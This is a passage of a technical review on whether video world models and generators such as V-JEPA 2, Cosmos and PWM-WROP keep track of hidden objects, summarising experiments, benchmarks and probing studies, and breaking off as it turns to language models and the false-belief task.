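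The test needs controls because a model without memory would not score 50%. If it filled the band with plain background, the test would count the ball as absent in nearly every scene. Xie and Alanwar measure this baseline with scenes that never contain a ball. In their exit control, the ball rolls out of the frame just as the band disappears from the input, so the input has shown a ball but gives no evidence of one in the band. They also calculate what a model would score if it copied the features of the last visible view into every later moment.

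### How quickly the ball disappears from the prediction

V-JEPA 2 comes in three sizes, called ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g from smallest to largest. Each cell in the table gives the share of scenes that count as present, first for a moving ball and then for a stationary one.

| Seconds since last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 58% / 95% | 0% / 25% | 3% / 23% | 2% / 12% |
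| ViT-H | 92% / 100% | 0% / 83% | 18% / 63% | 3% / 52% |
| ViT-g | 98% / 100% | 17% / 12% | 10% / 27% | 3% / 3% |
| ViT-H, no ball ever drawn | 30% / 67% | 0% / 23% | 2% / 7% | 0% / 0% |
| Copy of the last view (ViT-H features) | 98% / 92% | 100% / 80% | 92% / 98% | 58% / 98% |

With ViT-H, the share of scenes in which the moving ball counts as present falls from 92% to 0% in one step. Even the 92% is less impressive than it looks, because at that first step a ball also counts as present in 30% of the scenes that never contained one. Having to work out a new position doesn't explain the drop, because the ball rolls at 24 pixels per second and so moves only about six pixels in 0.27 seconds, less than half the width of one patch. The ball's size doesn't matter either, since from half a second on, ViT-H's score for a moving ball is between 1% and 3% for all four sizes, with radii from 4 to 32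 pixels.

Xie and Alanwar add a third version of the scene, in which the ball stops at the last position shown to the model. From 0.8 seconds on, the prediction is still closest to the version without a ball in 60–97% of decisions, so the model evidently doesn't freeze the ball in place.

V-JEPA 2 retains some information about a stationary ball once it is hidden. From half a second to the end of the window, the ViT-H model averages 41%, ViT-L 16% and ViT-g 13%, while the controls never exceed 7%. Repeating the features of the last frame showing the ball would score 97% or 98%.

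In a further experiment, Xie and Alanwar made the band visible again for the last four frames, with the ball in it. An observer who saw a ball roll out of view and reappear further along would conclude that it had been in between. V-JEPA 2's predictions for the gap stayed nearly the same, except at the last hidden step, right before the ball reappeared, where the score rose from 0% to 15%. The predictor seems to fill in a hidden region mainly from whatever is next to it in space and time.

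### An unfamiliar question

V-JEPA 2's training did not include this kind of question. It hid blocks that together covered about 90% of the picture, and they stayed hidden for the whole clip. The main test hides one band, only after the ball has been visible there, and leaves everything around it in view. The model might keep track of the ball if the test looked more like its training.

To check this, Xie and Alanwar first hid a fixed block of the picture in every frame and let the ball roll into it after 2.1 seconds in plain view. One step after the ball went in, the scores were 52% for ViT-H, 33% for ViT-g and 8% for ViT-L, and none rose above 30% after that. The researchers then also hid a random 90% of the rest of the picture, leaving only the ball's approach fully visible. ViT-L and ViT-g again lost the ball at the next step, but ViT-H kept track of it in 87–95% of scenes until 1.1 seconds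 after it went in, compared with about 2% in the control. ViT-H's score then dropped to 27%.

ViT-H can keep track of a hidden moving ball for about a second, but only when little else is visible. When the surroundings are in full view, it apparently has an easier way to fill the gap and uses the ball's past much less. This limits the main result considerably, because "lost within 0.3 seconds" describes only what happens when the surroundings are visible. That is still the situation that matters for most practical purposes, since the rest of the room usually stays in view when one object is hidden from a camera.

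The result with 90% hidden may also help explain how the same ViT-H model reached 84.2% on IntPhys in Xie and Alanwar's own run. The surprise test hides every later frame completely, so the predictor can't use visible surroundings from the same moment and has to rely on earlier frames.

### A trace below the threshold

A scene can count as absent even if the prediction still differs from what it would be without a ball. At 0.27 seconds, ViT-H's average signed distance is −0.030 for scenes with a hidden moving ball and −0.094 for scenes that never had a ball. This gap persists at every step to the end of the window and is too consistent to be chance.

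The signed distance is a poor guide to the size of this trace, because errors in unrelated features shrink it. Even a copy of the last view gets only +0.105 in the first step, although nearly all of its decisions are right. Xie and Alanwar therefore also measure how far the prediction has moved along the straight line from "absent" to "present":

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}},\; z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rangle}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert^2}$$

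They average the features over the region and measure the position along the line from the version without the ball, at 0, to the version with it, at 1. Errors perpendicular to this line don't affect the result.

| ViT-H, moving ball | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| No ball ever drawn | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Copy of the last view | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

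After half a second, the prediction is 0.29 above the floor and the copied view is 0.73 above it, so the prediction's trace of the ball is about 40% as strong as the copy's. The trace fades slowly and stays below the midpoint. In the exit control, the prediction stays within 0.03 of the floor, so the trace reflects a ball expected at this place rather than a general effect of having seen one.

It would be wrong to read 0.43 as a 43% belief that the ball is there, because there is no reason to expect a model trained on absolute error to produce outputs proportional to probabilities. Xie and Alanwar say they would need to calibrate their measures on a predictor whose correct probabilities are known. They prioritize the decision because it reflects what someone using the predictor's output would get. The trace is at least as relevant to the retention claim, because it shows that some information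 about the ball's location survives in the output for more than three seconds, even if the output resembles a scene without a ball.

### What the encoder knows about a closed box

The container experiments separate the encoder from the predictor most clearly. An opaque box closes over the ball, then either moves along the row or stays still. The box remains visible throughout, and when it opens, the predictor has to predict what is inside.

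ViT-H almost always predicts an empty box. With a moving box, the object counts as present in 5% of scenes if the box opens after half a second, 2% after one second and none after two. With a stationary box, that share never exceeds 17%.

The encoder has the information the predictor would need. Xie and Alanwar trained a linear probe on the patches that show the closed box. For 3.5 seconds after the box closed, the probe detected with 91–100% accuracy whether a ball was inside. The box never opens in these clips, so no later frame reveals its contents.

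The encoder processes all 32 frames of a window at once, so when it computes the features of the closed box, it can directly use frames in which the ball was still visible. This is not quite the same as remembering the ball. If the ball had gone into the box before the window began, the encoder would have no such frames to use.

The difference between encoder and predictor could also arise because they were measured differently, one with a trained probe and the other by its distance to two references. To check this, Xie and Alanwar trained a probe to detect a visible ball in the encoder's reference features and applied it unchanged to the predictor's output. It detected a ball in 2% of scenes when the box had been closed for half a second and in none after longer delays. But a new probe trained on the predictor's output could distinguish a box that a ball had entered from an empty one with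 at least 99% accuracy. The predictor's output therefore depends on what went into the box, but it doesn't contain the features that the encoder would produce for a visible ball.

In videos of real hands, the encoder itself loses information about the hidden object. Xie and Alanwar took videos of people closing and reopening a hand, and digitally added a coin to the palm before it closed. A probe on the hand's patches detected the coin with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but 56–59% once it closed. A hand changes shape as it closes, and the footage is much less uniform than the rendered scenes, so the result for rigid boxes may not apply widely.

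### Why a ball that left the frame is a necessary control

Xie and Alanwar adapted the test to two other models. For VideoMAE, which fills in pixels, they had to give the ball a checked pattern. VideoMAE predicts pixel values after normalising each patch, which makes all plain surfaces look alike, so the test had counted a ball as present in up to 100% of scenes without one. With the pattern, the large VideoMAE retained information about the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds after it went out of sight, and the smaller versions retained nothing about any ball.

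Cosmos predicts a compressed code one token at a time, using only past tokens, so its surprise can be measured directly as negative log-probability. Xie and Alanwar showed it a ball going into a box, then compared the log-probabilities of the box opening to reveal the ball and opening empty. A ball is harder to predict than a plain surface, so the raw difference favours the empty box whatever the model retains. They therefore subtracted the same difference for two controls, a box that never held a ball and a ball that left the frame just as the box closed. Positive values in the table, in nats, mean that Cosmos gave the ball a higher probability, relative to the empty box, than it did in the control.

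| Box and time hidden | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary, 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving, 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving, 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

Cosmos is more likely to predict a ball after seeing one, wherever the ball went. With a moving box, a ball that rolls out of the frame strengthens Cosmos's prediction of a ball in the box by about 23 nats after one second, slightly more than a ball that went into the box does. Cosmos predicts the ball more strongly when it is inside than when it has left only if the box is stationary. A comparison with only a box that never held a ball makes Cosmos seem to remember the ball in all four cases, and for the moving box that difference is positive in at least 90% of the 30 scenes.

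This control would be useful in any test of memory for hidden objects, because a general tendency to predict recently seen objects is easy to mistake for knowledge of where they are. Xie and Alanwar can't explain why the values for the moving box are negative. They also ran Cosmos below its training resolution, using their own reimplementation of the network, so the exact figures are less certain than the contrast between the two boxes.

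### What a little more training changes

V-JEPA 2's failure with boxes might be a limit of feature prediction, or its training might not have required it to learn about boxes. Xie and Alanwar left the encoder unchanged and trained the ViT-H predictor for another 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Afterward, the ball counted as present in 100% of scenes at every delay up to 2.9 seconds, whether the box moved or stayed still, and it counted as present in at most 2% of the control scenes.

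A perfect score is unsurprising because the training and test scenes came from the same rendering program. When the researchers placed the moving box over frames of natural video, the score was still 85–97%. Only the background was new, so it is unclear whether the predictor would handle a different renderer or a real box.

The new expectation also seems rigid. When the last frames of the ordinary rolling-ball test showed the band empty, the retrained predictor still placed the ball there in 65–100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. But a predictor trained on natural video, in which regions disappeared partway through a clip, used this kind of evidence. Its score at 0.8 seconds fell from 63% to 5% when the final frames showed no ball. Xie and Alanwar therefore describe what the predictor learns from the box training as a prior.

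The same 3,000 steps raised ViT-H's accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether this gain was independent evidence that the model had learned about hidden objects, the researchers trained other copies of the predictor on scenes from the same renderer, without the training on opening boxes. Objects moved normally in one set of scenes, and nothing moved in another. In the third, the program redrew every object at a random place in each frame, so no object persisted from one frame to the next.

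| ViT-H predictor | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, minimum over contexts | Hidden moving ball at 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% | at most 17% |
| Trained on boxes that open | 93.3% | 91.4% | – | 100% |
| Trained on moving objects | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% | at most 30% |
| Trained on static objects | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% | at most 30% |
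| Trained on objects that don't persist | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% | at most 30% |

Training on objects that don't persist raised the IntPhys score by 4.5 points (95% interval 0.6 to 8.8), though it can hardly teach object permanence. Xie and Alanwar attribute this part of the gain to the model adapting to computer-generated scenes. Training on static objects gave almost the same IntPhys score as training on moving ones, but did little to improve results for a hidden moving ball. The ranking also changes with the scoring rule. Training on static objects gives a better result than training on non-persistent ones with two context frames, but about the same result with the minimum over context lengths. A higher IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps better track of hidden objects.

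The results for non-persistent objects also raise doubts about Xie and Alanwar's test. Copies of the predictor trained on these objects kept a hidden moving ball in 95% of scenes at half a second and a stationary one in at least 88% for the whole window, even though their training included no objects that persisted. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that, on this renderer, their test can't separate learned persistence from familiarity with the scenes or a habit of copying. This problem mainly affects scores that rise after training on such scenes, but it also leaves open whether the released models do badly partly because the scenes are unfamiliar.

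Another reason for caution is that Xie and Alanwar couldn't reproduce published IntPhys scores. With the minimum over context lengths, their ViT-H gets 70.0%, while published V-JEPA scores range from 87% to 98%. They varied only the context length, while Garrido and colleagues also tried several window sizes and frame rates. With two context frames, ViT-L gets 61.4% and ViT-g 54.2%, far below ViT-H. They can't explain this gap either. These discrepancies affect comparisons between their own copies of one model less than comparisons with other studies.

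V-JEPA 2 can also improve without any rendered scenes. Xie and Alanwar trained ViT-L, including its encoder, for another 16,000 steps on natural video, hiding blocks for the whole clip as in its original training. After two runs on videos of people and robots handling things, it held on to a hidden moving ball for 1.3 and 1.1 seconds, and after training on internet clips, for 1.6 seconds. So neither feature prediction nor this way of hiding blocks prevents a model from holding on to a hidden object. The researchers don't know which other difference from the original training was responsible. Oddly, these models still lost a stationary ball, scoring 15–37% after one second.

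### Magic tricks and real hands

Magicians make objects seem to vanish from closed hands, so films of magic tricks can be used to study violated expectations in real video. Xie and Alanwar used three collections of such films with human ratings of surprise, including one that marks 99 moments viewers found surprising. They measured the error of all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 in six ways, including error in the region of the hand and error after subtracting the effect of movement. At the moments that surprised people, the error was no more informative than the amount of movement in the picture.

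This agrees with the earlier finding that prediction error tends to follow motion, but it provides little evidence about hidden objects in particular. Only 3 of the 99 moments fell within a second of a detectable hand reopening, so viewers were mostly reacting to something else. A trick can also be surprising because of what the magician says or because the audience knows how cards normally work. Many of the tricks hide the object for longer than V-JEPA 2 can keep track of a ball. The object was typically hidden for 1.5 seconds in one collection and 3 seconds in another, according to automatic labels that nobody checked by hand.

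The clips of real hands with a digital coin gave the researchers more control. When they trained only the predictor, on hands that had either held a coin or never had one, it learned a shortcut. It predicted a coin in 75% of the hands that had closed on one, but also in every hand from which the coin had been removed before it closed. The shortcut disappeared when the researchers also trained the encoder and included removed coins as a separate case. The model then predicted the coin correctly in nearly all of 12 new clips, but only five of these had a version in which the coin was removed. The same training lowered its IntPhys score from 84.2% to 27.2% in one run and 30.6% in another, well below chance. Xie and Alanwar note among their study's limits that nobody has yet run the two-version test on the released V-JEPA 2 models using ordinary film of one thing passing behind another.

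### Readable information and used information

The closed box shows why finding information in a model does not establish that the model uses it. A probe learns to find whatever the experimenter trains it to find. The predictor learned to reduce its error on hidden blocks of natural video, which may not have required using information about what boxes contain. A probe could even detect the ball in the raw pixels of the first frames, before the model has processed them, so detection alone is not evidence that the model predicts the ball will reappear.

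Most probes of video models don't test for information about a hidden object. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained linear probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, rose abruptly to about 85–95% around a third of the way through the network, and declined towards the output. This pattern held for violations of object permanence, shape and continuity, and also appeared in the largest VideoMAEv2 model. But the encoder had received the whole video, so the probe could succeed by detecting that the ending didn't fit the beginning, without any information about the object while it was hidden.

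The decline towards the output could affect prediction, since the predictor normally receives only the encoder's final features. Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer's features and ran the surprise test on IntPhys. Features from the middle third worked best, but those from the first layer also worked well, even though linear probes had found almost nothing there. The predictor presumably computed the rest itself, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.

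*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* supports the same caution by comparing probes. On pairs of nearly identical videos, its most powerful probe reached 95.0% with V-JEPA's features, while a linear probe reached only 47.5%. The paper also finds little information in early layers, but on these pairs V-JEPA 2's score with a small neural network as the probe was highest at the final layer, so scores do not always decline towards the output. Its conclusions are explicitly about what a probe can recover, not what the models use.

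To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, an experimenter has to change something inside the model and observe the effect. Attention is the operation by which each patch draws on others. Joseph and colleagues blocked it between patches close together in time, only in the layers where the IntPhys probe's accuracy rises. That probe's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while the accuracy of a probe that classified still photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. This is good evidence that these layers produce the information the IntPhys probe reads. But the intervention was blunt. The clip has only eight time steps, and the block removed at least four of them for every patch, which would probably have impaired any method of comparing different moments.

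Joseph and colleagues also tested whether the encoder uses the direction of motion to assess plausibility, as a physics engine might. The features that indicate direction and those that separate possible from impossible videos overlap no more than random sets of features would. The attention experiments also suggest that the two are separate. One way of blocking attention removed almost all the information about direction but left the IntPhys probe at 61.7%. The temporal block left most of that information intact but reduced the probe to chance. They conclude that the encoder has no compact, reusable description of motion. Their evidence makes a shared description in these layers unlikely, but an earlier layer could still use direction to compute something that a later layer stores separately.

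In the most direct intervention, the researchers changed V-JEPA 2's features for a visible rolling ball to indicate a different direction of movement. Changing one feature direction had almost no effect. When they changed about twenty sets of features together, a separate probe decoded the new direction with an average error of 12 degrees, compared with 83 degrees before the change. But they did not measure whether this altered V-JEPA 2's prediction of where the ball would go next. For a hidden object, the corresponding experiment would remove the ball from the features of the closed box and check whether the predictor's output for the open box changes.

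## Do video generators bring hidden objects back correctly?

The tests described so far measure a model's response to a finished video. A harder test gives a video generator a clip that ends while an object is out of sight, and the generator has to show the object's return. Generators often make mistakes, such as adding balls, opening the wrong cup, or bringing back an object as it was when the camera turned away, even though it should have changed since. One model trained on a large set of such scenes competes with the best commercial systems, but only on the kinds of scene it was trained on.

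### How an object gets lost

To continue a clip, a typical diffusion model compresses it and puts random noise only where frames are missing. At every denoising step, a transformer uses the given frames to help generate the new ones. If a ball disappears from view during the clip, the earlier frames that showed it are therefore the only record of it. The procedure has no list of objects and no step that updates a hidden ball's position.

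The ball can disappear because the generator no longer receives those frames. One model discussed below takes in only the last 57 frames of a clip, or 2.4 seconds. Even when the frames are still available, the network has to work out from them where the ball should be. Training doesn't necessarily force the network to do this, because training rewards videos that look real, and two balls leaving a tunnel look as real as three to anyone who didn't see how many went in.

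*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark and found that the generators of its time, including Sora, Runway and Pika, had a very limited understanding of physics, which was unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. The study appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2026, and a follow-up, *Physics-IQ Verified*, came out the same year. Newer generators have replaced the ones it tested, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, but a realistic video is still weak evidence of correct physics.

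### Three balls in a tunnel

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, built 150 small programs that each render many variations of one kind of scene. Most clips last five seconds, and the program cuts each one in half just before the key event. The generator receives the first half and a written prompt, and must produce the second half. The researchers rendered 10,000 training clips per program and created a 300-question test, with two questions per program. They also made their own model, PWM-WROP, by training NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano for one pass through the 1.5 million training clips.

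| Task family | Programs | What the second half should show | Rank of PWM-WROP among 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing behind something | 26 | The object comes out on the far side, unchanged | 3 |
| Covered while at rest | 29 | The same objects in the same arrangement | 1 |
| Inside a container | 35 | The object has moved with its container | 3 |
| Obstruction | 20 | An object passes only through a hole that is large enough | 5 |
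| Drop | 21 | An object falls once its support is gone | 2 |
| Collision | 19 | All objects survive and move apart | 8 |

In one scene of the first family, three coloured balls roll along parallel lanes into an opaque tunnel. In a correct continuation, all three come out, each in its own lane and at the right time. If a ball needs one second to cross the tunnel, it should reappear 24 frames after it went in. There are six possible arrangements of the three balls across the lanes, so a generator that retained only the colours would get the arrangement right one time in six.

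PWM-WROP brought all three balls back in their lanes. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 ended with four balls in the wrong lanes. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear failure of object permanence, but their description of the model gives another possible reason. Gemini Omni Flash is one of seven editing models in the study, which repaint the given clip frame by frame and, according to the researchers, can't depict what happens after it ends. The extra ball is still an error, but this test is poorly suited to a model that can't show the balls coming out.

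### What the rankings measure

Twenty people compared the continuations in pairs without knowing which model had made them. They chose the better one or called it a tie, considering the prompt, the naturalness of the motion and object permanence together. The researchers converted the choices into ratings with an average of 1,500. A difference of $d$ points predicts that the higher-rated model wins with probability

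$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

| Model | How it uses the given clip | Rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Regenerates the event | 1724 (1629–1865) |
| MiniMax H3 | Regenerates the event | 1724 (1645–1838) |
| PWM-WROP | Continues it | 1680 (1604–1782) |
| Seedance 2.5 | Regenerates the event | 1650 (1554–1752) |
| Runway Aleph 2 | Edits it | 1518 (1425–1622) |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Edits it | 1493 (1404–1573) |
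| Grok Imagine | Continues it | 1457 (1363–1555) |
| MAGI-1 | Continues it | 1248 (1137–1316) |

PWM-WROP should beat Seedance 2.5 about 54% of the time and Grok Imagine about 78% of the time. The top four models' intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain. The ranking uses 361 comparisons, so at most 722 of the roughly 4,200 generated clips contributed to it. Each model appeared in only about 5 to 14 comparisons per task family, which makes the ranks in the earlier table rough.

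A rating also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. A model can win most of its comparisons while making serious mistakes if its rivals make worse ones. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 share first place, yet both generated videos of a ball rolling through a hole half its width.

A continuation can closely match the correct video without showing the event at all, because most of the picture is scenery. Gemini Omni Flash scores higher than PWM-WROP on structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two pictures are (0.937 against 0.917), but that doesn't mean it shows the event more accurately.

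### Does the training carry over to new scenes?

We can't answer that question from this exam. PWM-WROP trained on an earlier rendering of the same 150 programs used for the exam, and no other model in the study did. Zhang and colleagues held back individual clips from the training, but they didn't hold back any type of scene. They also didn't rank Cosmos3-Nano without this training, so the ratings don't show how much the training improved it. They caution that the models also differ in architecture, so training alone may not explain PWM-WROP's 220-point lead over Grok Imagine.

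The researchers also leave unclear how much the clips from one program differ. They say that features such as path and hiding time vary, but elsewhere they describe a random seed that changes only colour, material and lighting. This matters in a scene where three cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one. After half a turn, the cup now at the back should lift to reveal the ball. PWM-WROP did this correctly. Seedance 2.5 turned the table but lifted the cup at the front and showed the ball there. If every training clip of this scene has the same half turn, a model can pass by always showing the ball at the back, without following the cup.

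Some programs make a fixed answer less useful. In one, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places. The outcome varies from clip to clip, so a rule about final positions isn't enough. A better test of transfer would leave whole programs, such as every turntable, out of training and use them only in the exam.

### When the camera looks away

The camera can also hide an object by turning away, as in IntPhys 2. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* to test whether an event continues while it is out of view. In their example, a cat on a bedroom floor is about to jump onto the bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed.

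The WRBench benchmark has 25 families of scenes. Each comes in four versions, depending on whether an object moves to a new place and whether it changes in some other way, for example by folding or tipping over. The researchers collected 9,600 videos from 23 generators. The object disappeared and returned clearly enough to judge in only 2,073 of them (22%). Several commercial models kept the object in view for almost the whole video. Only 3.3% of Kling v2.6's videos met this standard, compared with 73% for Gen3C, which builds a three-dimensional record of the scene from a source video.

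A vision-language model then answered yes-or-no questions about each return, such as whether the event had reached its proper end. The score is the average probability the model gave to the correct answers, so 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of the videos were right. To check the scores, people compared 136 pairs of videos. They favoured the opposite video from the model in eight pairs when judging the object's state and in one when judging its position.

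Gen3C scored 0.64 for state after the return, and most other models scored between 0.55 and 0.70. In one model family, increasing the size from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters raised the share of usable returns from 13.8% to 18.2% but lowered the state score from 0.657 to 0.621. These state scores seem to come from about 69 and 91 videos, respectively, and one model's usable videos may be harder than the other's. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models do worse on state, but it does count against a large benefit from size.

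Lu and colleagues conclude that generators bring an object back in the state it was in when the camera left it. Their best evidence is that Gen3C scores 0.71 when an object has moved but 0.56 when it has changed in place. A stored record of surfaces helps to redraw a scene, but it can't include later changes. Models with other kinds of memory don't solve the problem either. HyDRA, which has a dedicated memory for objects that leave the picture, followed the requested camera path best but had the lowest state score, 0.445. LiveWorld, which simulates events out of view, reached 0.600, and one of its typical errors is to bring the subject back twice.

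However, the scores don't show that hiding the object causes the errors. In 14 of the 23 models, the state score is higher after the return than while the object is in view. This suggests that many generators have trouble producing the event at all, but it doesn't show that hiding helps, because the two scores come from different sets of videos. Changing an object in place also lowered the average score for its position by 0.114 while it was visible, a larger drop than in either score after the return. To isolate the effect of hiding, researchers would have to compare the same event with and without the camera turning away, using only models that complete the event when the camera doesn't turn away.

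*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) independently finds a related bias. Its benchmark interrupts the view of processes that should continue by themselves, such as a burning fire. Generators with camera control strongly tended to produce static scenes, and they followed the camera instructions less well when the scene did change.

Both benchmarks also have the weakness of relying on automatic judges. *World Observer* (2026) objects that a vision-language model can only rate whether an object's return looks natural, while the correct place depends on where the object moved while out of view. This objection is weaker for WRBench, where the judge is asked about a specified outcome, and stronger for scenes with several moving objects, where many arrangements would look natural. *World Observer* proposes generating a panoramic video along with the camera's view, so that there is always a picture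 of what the camera misses.

### Detecting a change with geometry

In a scene where nothing moves except the camera, a program can check a reappearance by measuring it. Gu, Hur and colleagues (2025), in *GeCo*, combine two measurements for each pair of frames. The motion measurement, $m$, is the difference between how a pixel moved and how the camera's movement should have shifted it. The depth measurement, $s$, compares the distance of a surface in the current frame, $D_c$, with the distance that the other frame implies for the same spot, $D_{i \to c}$:

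$$s = \frac{|D_c - D_{i \to c}|}{D_c} \qquad\qquad M = \sqrt{(v\,m)^2 + s^2}$$

The switch $v$ is 1 where both frames show the same surface and 0 elsewhere, so the combined error $M$ includes motion only where the surfaces match. Suppose a wall three metres away passes out of view, and when the spot is visible again, a rubber duck stands in front of the wall, two metres away. The motion measurement leaves out the duck, as it would any object that had merely been hidden before. The depth measurement gives $|2 - 3|/2 = 0.5$, a large error.

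OccluBench tests this with 30 clips in which an empty spot goes out of view and comes back with a new object on it. The researchers marked the new objects in 1,654 frames and measured how well each method ranks the new object's pixels above all others. A perfect score is 100%.

| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Motion alone | 4.4% |
| MEt3R, an earlier method that compares image features | 46.5% |
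| Depth alone | 62.4% |
| Motion and depth together | 83.5% |

OccluBench tests the detector, not video generators, because people planted the errors. Those errors are all objects that appear from nowhere. A missing object would also change the depth, but a red cup that came back blue with the same shape would not. The method assumes a static scene, so it suits the simplest cases of permanence, where nothing should change, but it would count a correctly rolling ball as an error.

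Gu and colleagues also scored eight generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, on 2,560 videos of static scenes. Those scores average only over surfaces visible in both compared frames, so they are little help in judging whether hidden things came back correctly. Videos also score better when hardly anything moves. LTX-Video was among the most consistent models, but its camera moved much less than in most other models' videos.

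### Information that doesn't reach the picture

A video generator might compute the right ending even when it draws the wrong one. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that video diffusion models contain physical information that their videos don't show. They examined small versions of the generators Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video.

To see how a generator processes a given video, they ran it backwards. Normally, the network estimates at each step how the noisy video should change, and the program adds a small part of that change. Esmati and Nath's team started from a finished, compressed video and subtracted the changes instead:

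$$Z_k = Z_{k+1} - \Delta t \; v_\theta(Z_{k+1}, t_{k+1})$$

Here $Z_k$ is the video at step $k$, $\Delta t$ is the step size and $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the change. The procedure ends in noise from which the generator can roughly recreate the video. During this procedure, the researchers recorded the output of every transformer block and trained linear probes on these outputs to tell possible from impossible videos.

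At the halfway point between noise and video, probes on Wan's blocks were right 81.3% of the time on average across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2. Each probe judged single videos. These averages include all of a network's blocks, which puts a model at a disadvantage if a linear probe can read little from its early layers. Joseph and colleagues found such layers in V-JEPA 2, and the accuracy in its best layers was similar to the 88.9% in Wan's best block. So the generators seem to hold about as much readable information as V-JEPA 2. On the harder IntPhys 2, every model scored between about 55% and 68%.

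Esmati and colleagues also report that probes on the compressed video, before it enters the transformer, did no better than chance. They infer that the transformer creates the physical signal, but the information must already be in the compressed video, because the transformer has no other source of information about what happens there. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) explains that processing can't add information but can make it easier for a given kind of probe to extract. In IntPhys, for example, possible and impossible videos share their beginnings and endings, so a linear probe can't tell them apart using features that describe each moment separately. The transformer makes the difference easier to detect by relating the beginning to the ending.

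That is a real computation, but it doesn't show what the paper's title suggests. Like the probes of Joseph and colleagues, these read a complete video that somebody else made, so they can succeed by detecting that an ending doesn't fit. The researchers combine two separate findings, that generators make physical mistakes and that generators' features distinguish correct from incorrect videos made by other people. They did not look for an object's correct position in a run where the generator itself brought the object back wrongly.

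Esmati and colleagues also found some evidence linking this information to generation. They added noise to one block at a time while Wan produced a video, then used the probes to score the result. Videos got the lowest plausibility scores when the noise was in the early blocks, although the probes had worked best on the middle and later blocks. Damage to early blocks probably harms many aspects of a video, so this result doesn't isolate physics. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that their causal evidence is partial.

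Another result suggests that a generator may not need the signal that the probes read to produce a convincing video. When the researchers ran Wan backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still recreated the original video with mild losses, but the probes' accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. They take this to mean that the information lies along the exact path from noise to video, which larger steps don't follow closely.

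*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) uses probes to read exact quantities such as speed and gravity from generators. The probes partly transfer to new scenes, which makes it less likely that they rely on peculiarities of one set of videos. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models* mentions that Esmati and others used probes to discard implausible videos before the generator had finished them. If a probe can help choose between candidate videos, the generator's features contain useful information that it doesn't fully use in its ordinary output.

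### What a wrong or a right return proves

A wrong reappearance doesn't prove that the generator lost track of the object. Generators start from random noise, so the same clip can lead to different endings. If a generator puts the ball under the correct cup in 70% of its attempts, any single video has a 30% chance of showing a failure. Repeating the attempt with new noise would show whether the error is occasional or consistent. An exam with two questions per scene can't distinguish the two.

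A consistent error can also arise when the model draws the ending. Seedance 2.5 showed the ball under the front cup, so its video preserved the ball's existence and original position. The model may have lost the link between the ball and the moving cup, or its network may have contained that link without using it to draw the ending, and the video would look the same either way. The second explanation is possible in a related kind of model, V-JEPA 2, whose encoder retained the contents of a closed box while its predictor nearly always predicted an empty one.

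Success is ambiguous too, because a generator may be reproducing a common ending rather than tracking the hidden object. In real and simulated videos, balls that roll into tunnels usually come out, and furniture stays where it is. Esmati and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kang and others in which generators given unfamiliar mechanics imitated the nearest example from their training. Gu and colleagues found that a learned pattern can even override an instruction. Generators prompted for a globe that stands still kept making it spin, perhaps because most globes in their training videos do.

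In the tunnel scene, a generator could get the lanes and timing from a pattern, but not the colours if these vary from clip to clip. Matching the colours to the lanes is therefore good evidence that it uses frames from the first half, although it could do this by copying each colour straight along its lane. Copying would fail if two balls visibly changed lanes just before the tunnel, or if one rolled out through a side door before the others emerged. The last frames before the cut could be identical in all these versions, with the balls inside the tunnel, so any reliable difference between the continuations would have to come from the generator's use of earlier frames.

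## Do language models track facts that a text has put out of sight?

Memory for hidden things is easier to test in text than in video. An experimenter can change one event early in a story, keep the last sentence the same, and measure how the next-word probabilities change. Most studies concern either the state of the described world, such as what is in a box after several moves, or what a character believes after missing a change. Language models' predictions depend on both to some extent, but part of their apparent sensitivity to beliefs is a response to particular words. A model may also work out the answer from earlier text when asked, instead of keeping track along the way.

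### A worked example

The usual test of beliefs is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner gave to children in 1983. In a well-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back for it, she should look in the basket, because she didn't see Anne move it.

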